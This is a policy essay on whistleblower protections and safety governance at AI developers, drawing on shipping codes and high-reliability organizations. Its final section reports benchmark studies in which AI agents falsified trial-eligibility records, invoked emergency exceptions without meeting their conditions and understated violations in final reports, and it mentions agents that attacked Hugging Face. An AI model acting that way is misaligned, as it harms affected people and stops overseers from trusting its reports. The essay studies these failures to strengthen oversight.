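Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former staff from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

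In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that covered criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to accept public disclosure if other routes failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

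OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. Employees can go to a manager, the legal department or an anonymous hotline, and OpenAI promises not to punish them for it. OpenAI also recognizes their right to contact government agencies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" as one way of detecting a safety incident, but does not describe what an employee should do if a manager ignores the warning.

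Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff an anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a way to take complaints about that officer to a director, and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. On paper, then, an evaluator at Anthropic had a way to bypass the executive who approves releases.

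In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI developers' safety practices, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 has since required companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their policies. Publishing them would let outsiders check who receives a complaint and whether that person is also responsible for the release date. It would also help people decide whether to take a job at the company.

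### The resignations and letters of 2026

Two researchers left AI developers with public warnings in February 2026, Scripps News reported, though neither described an order to skip a safety procedure. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organization's principles really guided what it did. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, fearing that the company would use people's private confessions to influence them.

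Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had much more effect. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and later said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his fears. The Irish Times reported that an Anthropic employee told colleagues, "It's what we've all been saying." Researchers still employed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then voiced fears under their own names. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested, so he probably gave up a lot of money.

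Coxon's departure started a public debate, but it also removed a worried person from the company. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, raised this problem that week when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and urged people who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The group wants to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. This could make refusal safer, since a company can replace one evaluator much more easily than a whole testing team. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, and it's less clear whether the law would cover a protest about danger to the public.

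More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, also from 2026, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signatories. His signature made the letter more influential and probably safer for his staff to sign. Because he supported it, the letter is weak evidence of whether staff can safely oppose their own chief executive, for example by telling him to delay a launch.

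### Shares, secrets and lawful danger

OpenAI's 2024 concession protected employees' vested shares, but an employee who resigns or is fired normally still loses her unvested ones. She might recover their value in a lawsuit, but only after years of uncertainty, and a rising share price makes the potential loss larger. That prospect can discourage her from refusing or reporting an order even if the company never threatens her. Employees on work visas have even more to lose, because they may have to leave the country if they can't find another job quickly.

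Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A careless disclosure could help somebody steal a model, bypass its safeguards or repeat a dangerous biology test. Competitors would gain from learning how a company trains its models. Managers might write down fewer doubts about a launch if they expected the press to publish them, and an employee who sees only part of the evidence may raise a false alarm. Leaked test results could also move the share price of a publicly traded developer.

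The California Legislature accepted some of these arguments. It exempted employees' reports under SB 53 from public-records requests and told officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on.

These are reasons to keep technical details from the public, but not to hide a danger from a regulator that can keep a secret. They are also a poor defence of non-disparagement agreements, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already covers secrets, while a ban on criticism silences even employees who reveal nothing confidential. Even without such a ban, a legal dispute with a large company can be exhausting for an individual. *Hawley Investigates Meta’s Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties* (McKinnon, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley accused Meta of using legal action to mistreat one of its critics.

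A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who thinks a four-day test is dangerous but legal can't safely rely on it. She might describe her worry in general terms without revealing the test results, but that would give the official little to investigate.

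Whoever receives the report also has to understand it and be able to act on it. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert, according to Transformer. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. If the company has already changed the rule to four days, the evaluator could make a fully protected report about a catastrophic risk, but the state might still have no power to delay the launch.

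## Which parts of the shipping model would work at an AI developer?

An AI developer could adopt shipping's designated person, written responsibilities and record-keeping with little change. It would have to redesign the captain's overriding authority, because no single person commands an AI model and experts disagree about when one is dangerous. Certificates would be the hardest to copy, because they matter in shipping only when ports and insurers can stop a ship from trading without them, and AI developers face very few comparable checks.

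### Overriding authority without a captain

A ship has one captain at a time, and everybody on board knows who it is. The captain can also rely on a shared understanding of what is dangerous. Sailors, shipowners and courts accept the same scale of wind strength, so a captain who refuses to sail into a force 10 storm doesn't have to explain why it might sink the ship.

Nobody at an AI developer is in that position. The research lead knows how the model works, the evaluators know how it behaved in tests, and the security staff know who might steal it. The chief executive can stop everything but, like a shipowner, has an interest in keeping to schedule. AI developers also have no equivalent of the storm scale. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether an AI model's behaviour is a worrying anomaly or normal. Two competent evaluators might disagree in good faith about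 an odd result, and a manager in a hurry can listen to the one who isn't worried.

A narrower power would avoid much of this problem. The evaluator could have the right to withhold a release if her team had not finished the required tests, whether or not she thought the model was dangerous. This would leave less room for argument, because it is easier to check whether the team finished the tests than to agree on what a strange result means.

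Some decisions still need judgement, and AI developers could assign responsibility for them the way the code for autonomous ships assigns command. As da Luz explains, several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, and each handover should give the new master enough time to understand the situation. An AI developer could name one person who can stop a model's training, another who can stop its testing and a third who can stop its release, and record each handover. Before the Hugging Face attack, several groups at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem between late May and early July, but it isn't clear that any of them was responsible for the whole problem.

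Under the ship code, the override should also be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it controls. This matters more for a training run than for a release, because a training run continues if nobody acts, while an unreleased model stays unreleased, like a ship that stays in port.

The SOLAS rule against interfering with a captain would be harder to copy because it protects the captain's "professional judgement". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every ship to have a captain and officers with appropriate qualifications, so a court can ask what a competent captain would have done. Evaluators have no licence or agreed training. A legislature could still forbid managers to restrict an evaluator's decision, but a court would have little to compare that decision with. A licence would also give evaluators a reason to refuse to sign for tests that nobody ran,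 since they could lose it for doing so.

### The designated person and the records

The role of designated person would work at an AI developer as long as someone at the top will listen and isn't the source of the pressure. Shipping created the role because crews work far from head office. An evaluator may work one floor below the chief executive, but she still needs a designated person who has no part in approving releases, whose pay doesn't depend on them, and who can go to the board's safety committee the same day.

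The choice of person matters too. Kroll and colleagues want organizations to accept and reward "curmudgeons", meaning pathologically critical thinkers. Most companies find such people tiresome, but a designated person who never irritates anyone is probably not doing much. The role would cost an AI developer one senior salary, though it would have as little power against the chief executive as it does in shipping.

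Record-keeping may work better at an AI developer than on a ship, since computers already log most of what happens. The code for autonomous ships requires logs that investigators can access and that are detailed enough to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. Companies must keep the data for at least 30 days. That minimum would be too short for AI, because OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs more than 30 days before the Hugging Face attack.

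### Certificates without ports

A ship's safety certificate is valuable because governments, ports and insurers act on it. The country where the ship is registered must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over it under the Law of the Sea convention, and foreign ports can detain the ship. Larger ships must also carry liability cover for fuel spills. The mutual clubs that provide most liability cover normally require valid safety certificates, so a shipowner who loses the certificates can lose the insurance too.

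No treaty gives governments a similar duty to control AI developers. The new AI laws in California, New York and the EU don't require developers to have insurance before releasing a model, and a company with as much cash as Anthropic could operate without it.

For AI models, the closest equivalent to a port is the European market, where the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. Port inspectors can stop a ship before it sails, but an AI model can cause harm before it reaches any market, as happened at Hugging Face.

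Governments could apply a control earlier, at the data centre, by forbidding operators to run very large training jobs for developers without a valid certificate. Few sites are big enough for such jobs, so officials could inspect them all. However, some developers own their data centres. Other operators would have to turn away customers who have promised them billions of dollars, whereas a port doesn't usually depend on one ship for its income.

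Someone would also have to do the certifying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at the leading companies, and a few outside reviews already exist. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, among other problems. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

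A good auditor should produce findings like this, and an outsider had less reason than Anthropic's own staff to avoid making it. A port inspector with an equally serious finding could keep the ship in port. METR could publish its criticism, but Anthropic's policy does not require the reviewer's agreement before a release.

### Can a company follow every procedure and still drift?

Barkett and colleagues argue that even with all these devices in place, a company could complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through the processes themselves. For example, a test produces an odd result, and reviewers find a plausible explanation and accept it. Nothing bad happens, so the next reviewers assume that such results are acceptable. Each decision is recorded and signed, and nobody has knowingly broken a rule.

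They contrast this with the "amoral calculator", a manager who breaks a rule after calculating that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Most safety rules are designed for such a person, and they work less well on a manager who sincerely believes the product is safe because the last one was. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar case at Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety in the 737 MAX, although the system differed in important ways on the new aircraft. An AI developer could just as easily argue that a new model is safe because customers have used the previous one for months without an accident.

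Barkett and colleagues propose several remedies besides independent safety staff and written answers to objections:

- Before a release, staff would write out a plausible chain of decisions that could lead to failure.
- Each more capable model would need its own evidence of safety, regardless of how well earlier models had behaved.
- Developers would release models in stages and move to the next stage only with positive evidence of safety.
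- An outside body like the US National Transportation Safety Board would investigate accidents and publish its findings in full.
- Developers would fund research into how models work internally, because evaluators can't correct what they can't see.

The paper's own cases support the argument unevenly. *Challenger* fits well, since NASA completed its reviews. Three Mile Island does not fit well, because the plant's operators failed to follow the process. By the time of the 1979 accident, they were used to handling small faults with informal workarounds, and their practice had moved far from the written procedures. Better enforcement might have helped.

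The three cases also don't show how often drift ends in disaster. American airlines competed fiercely between the late 1990s and 2010 and still became much safer.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about AI companies would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that a company is probably learning if it revises its safety policy after finding out something new about safety, and probably drifting if its revisions follow competitors' moves. By this test, the public record is mixed. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, while OpenAI introduced automatic alarms and pauses after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

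#### Organizations that seem not to drift

Other researchers studied organizations that had far fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes American aircraft carriers, whose crews are young and constantly changing. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could suspend flights without asking a superior. Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) draws general habits from this research, such as treating small failures as warnings and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

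One story from the carrier *Carl Vinson* shows what this requires. A sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders sent every aircraft in the air to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool. The next day, they commended him at a formal ceremony. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to postpone a launch because an evaluator admitted a mistake, and then thank her in front of the company.

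If this research is right, drift is not inevitable. But these researchers chose successes to study, just as Barkett and colleagues chose disasters. An aircraft carrier's crew also repeats the same operations thousands of times, learns within seconds whether a landing went well, and has no competitor trying to launch first. AI developers change their technology every few months and may take much longer to learn about a mistake.

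A good safety record can also owe a lot to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a series of close calls in the American nuclear weapons programme, despite its excellent record. The argument about drift is therefore a good reason to distrust complete paperwork, but it doesn't tell us how likely a disaster is. Its remedies resemble the carriers' habits in giving more power to the people who see a problem first, which is encouraging because the two groups of researchers started from opposite kinds of case.

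### The ten-day test under two systems

The evaluator whose testing time has shrunk from ten days to four would have a very different experience under a system that exists only on paper than under one that meets the five conditions.

#### A system on paper

The company's manual requires ten days of testing, a confidential hotline, an annual audit and a safety committee. On Monday, the evaluator learns that the model will ship on Friday. Her manager says the head of product is sorting out the schedule, but he doesn't order her to skip anything.

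On Tuesday, the head of product, who has the authority to change testing procedures, replaces "ten days" with "an appropriate period". The evaluator calls the hotline. The legal department opens a file and promises her an update within a month. On Thursday night she signs for the tests she has run, because the form doesn't cover the others, and the model ships on Friday.

In the spring, an auditor checks the four days of testing against the written requirement for "an appropriate period" and finds no deviation. The safety committee reads in a quarterly summary that one employee had a concern about scheduling. Because nothing has gone wrong, the next model's schedule allows four days for testing from the start.

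#### A system that meets the five conditions

The rule lists the tests and requires ten days of testing. Managers can change it, but the new version applies only to models whose testing hasn't begun. The release software blocks any model without a complete test record, unless a risk officer who has no part in the launch signs an exception. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to be brave on Monday to stop the launch, because if nobody runs the last six days of tests, the record stays incomplete and the software won't release the model without that exception.

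If a manager asks an employee to mark the tests as complete, she can call the designated person, who takes the matter to the head of the board's safety committee that afternoon. The manager would lose his bonus and possibly his job. It would be safer for him to request an exception under his own name and explain why he needs it.

The risk officer reviews the six missing days of testing. Three would repeat work that automated tools have already done, but the other three would look for a kind of misuse that testers found late in an earlier model, so she insists on those. The model ships after seven days of testing. An outside auditor receives the exception and her reasons that week, and has the legal power to suspend the release if the reasons are bad.

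The company has lost three days, probably for nothing, since most such tests find no serious problem. Managers will remember this when they next discuss the safety budget. They may also replace the risk officer with someone more agreeable, and the auditor would have to notice the change. Even a complete test does not prove safety. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash when they tested it.

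### What would deter the order?

A simple model illustrates how large a penalty would have to be. Suppose a company gains G by ordering a deviation and pays a fine F with probability q. The expected fine is q × F, so the fine deters the company only if q is greater than G ÷ F.

Let G be $50 million, which is about eleven hours of sales for a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion.

| Fine (F) | Chance of punishment needed to deter (G ÷ F) |
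|---|---|
| $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation | None is high enough |
| $120 million, a tenth of the European maximum | About 42 percent |
| $1.2 billion, the European maximum of 3 percent of turnover | About 4 percent |

Even if California caught the company every time, a $1 million fine would leave it $49 million better off. The European maximum looks much more effective, but regulators seldom impose it. The company pays the fine, while the manager keeps his bonus for launching on time, so F may be close to zero for him.

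The evaluator faces a similar calculation. Suppose she would lose $1 million in salary and unvested shares if the company fired her, and refusing to sign carries a 20 percent chance of dismissal. Refusing would cost her $200,000 on average, so she will refuse only if signing would trouble her more than losing that much. A law that cut the chance of dismissal to 5 percent would reduce the average cost to $50,000, as would a court that reliably restored three-quarters of what she lost.

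Her decision also affects the company's, because regulators may never hear about the order unless an employee reports it. If 5 percent of employees would report such an order, and regulators can prove half the reported cases, q is 2.5 percent, which is too low for even a $1.2 billion fine to deter the company. If 10 percent would report it, q rises to 5 percent and the same fine is enough. Protecting employees may therefore deter the company as much as raising the fine would.

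Rewards could increase reporting further. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, while SB 53 offers no such reward. But a reward tied to the fine could pay an evaluator a large sum for signing and then reporting the violation, and nothing for preventing it by refusing to sign.

The model describes the amoral calculator, a manager who weighs the fine before knowingly breaking a rule, so it is of little use against drift. A manager who honestly believes that four days are enough doesn't think he is ordering a deviation, so he won't weigh the fine. Fines are most useful against managers who know they are deviating, while a release lock works on both kinds of manager.

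### When the frontline worker is an AI agent

Shipping's rules assume that people do the work, which is becoming less true at AI developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as the model produces more code. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the percentages are rough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a system has to reproduce a published paper's results, which is similar to running a safety evaluation. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later.

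AI agents break rules to meet targets, even though they have no shares, visa or career to lose and retaliation wouldn't frighten them as it does an employee. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 fictional jobs in which the honest result fell short of a target. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a medical trial but found only 30. It changed the records of 25 others to make them look eligible.

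Each job came in two versions. One told the agent that it must achieve the result, and the other only described what was at stake. The share of runs with a serious violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model broke the rules at all, it had a target but no direct demand to meet it, like the crews and engineers in earlier accidents.

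A second experiment is more worrying for safety management systems, which consist largely of internal documents. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated organizations where finishing the task meant breaking a rule. The rule was sometimes in an internal document and sometimes in the user's instructions.

| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
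|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2 percent | 43.6 percent |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7 percent | 8.5 percent |

The agents had nearly always read the rule. In a sample of the document cases under pressure, 89 percent had written it down before breaking it. They most often broke it by using an emergency exception after the normal route was blocked, although its conditions weren't met. In the same sample, the six models with the most violations admitted them in fewer than half of their final reports.

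Neither experiment measures how often agents break rules in real companies. The situations were artificial, and Lee and colleagues tested only open models, which anyone can download, not the systems OpenAI or Anthropic use internally. Li and colleagues tested some of those companies' models, but both companies have since released newer ones. Newer models don't always break fewer rules. GPT-5.5 committed serious violations in 21.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.1.

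The results suggest that a company using agents as testers should put its safety rules in their instructions as well as in the manual, and require a person's approval for every exception. They also suggest that auditors should read the logs and not rely on the agent's own report. The agents in the second experiment had nobody to ask, because everyone who could approve an exception was away. A real developer could give its agents a way to contact the designated person.

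Human oversight becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Da Luz argues that a person who merely receives or confirms what a system produces isn't overseeing it. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of changes a day does little more than that, even if the company calls her responsible. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots, so adding another copy is probably a weaker check than adding another officer to a ship's bridge.

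A company can also retrain an AI tester that keeps stopping launches, or replace it with a model that stops fewer. Employment law wouldn't apply, whereas a human evaluator fired for insisting on ten days of testing could sue. The five conditions would therefore have to cover changes to the testers as well as the tests, with an independent person approving both.

One clear advantage of agents over human staff is that a manager usually has to give them their targets in writing. If the company keeps those instructions where the manager can't delete them, investigators could read the order itself, which they have rarely been able to do when managers pressured people.
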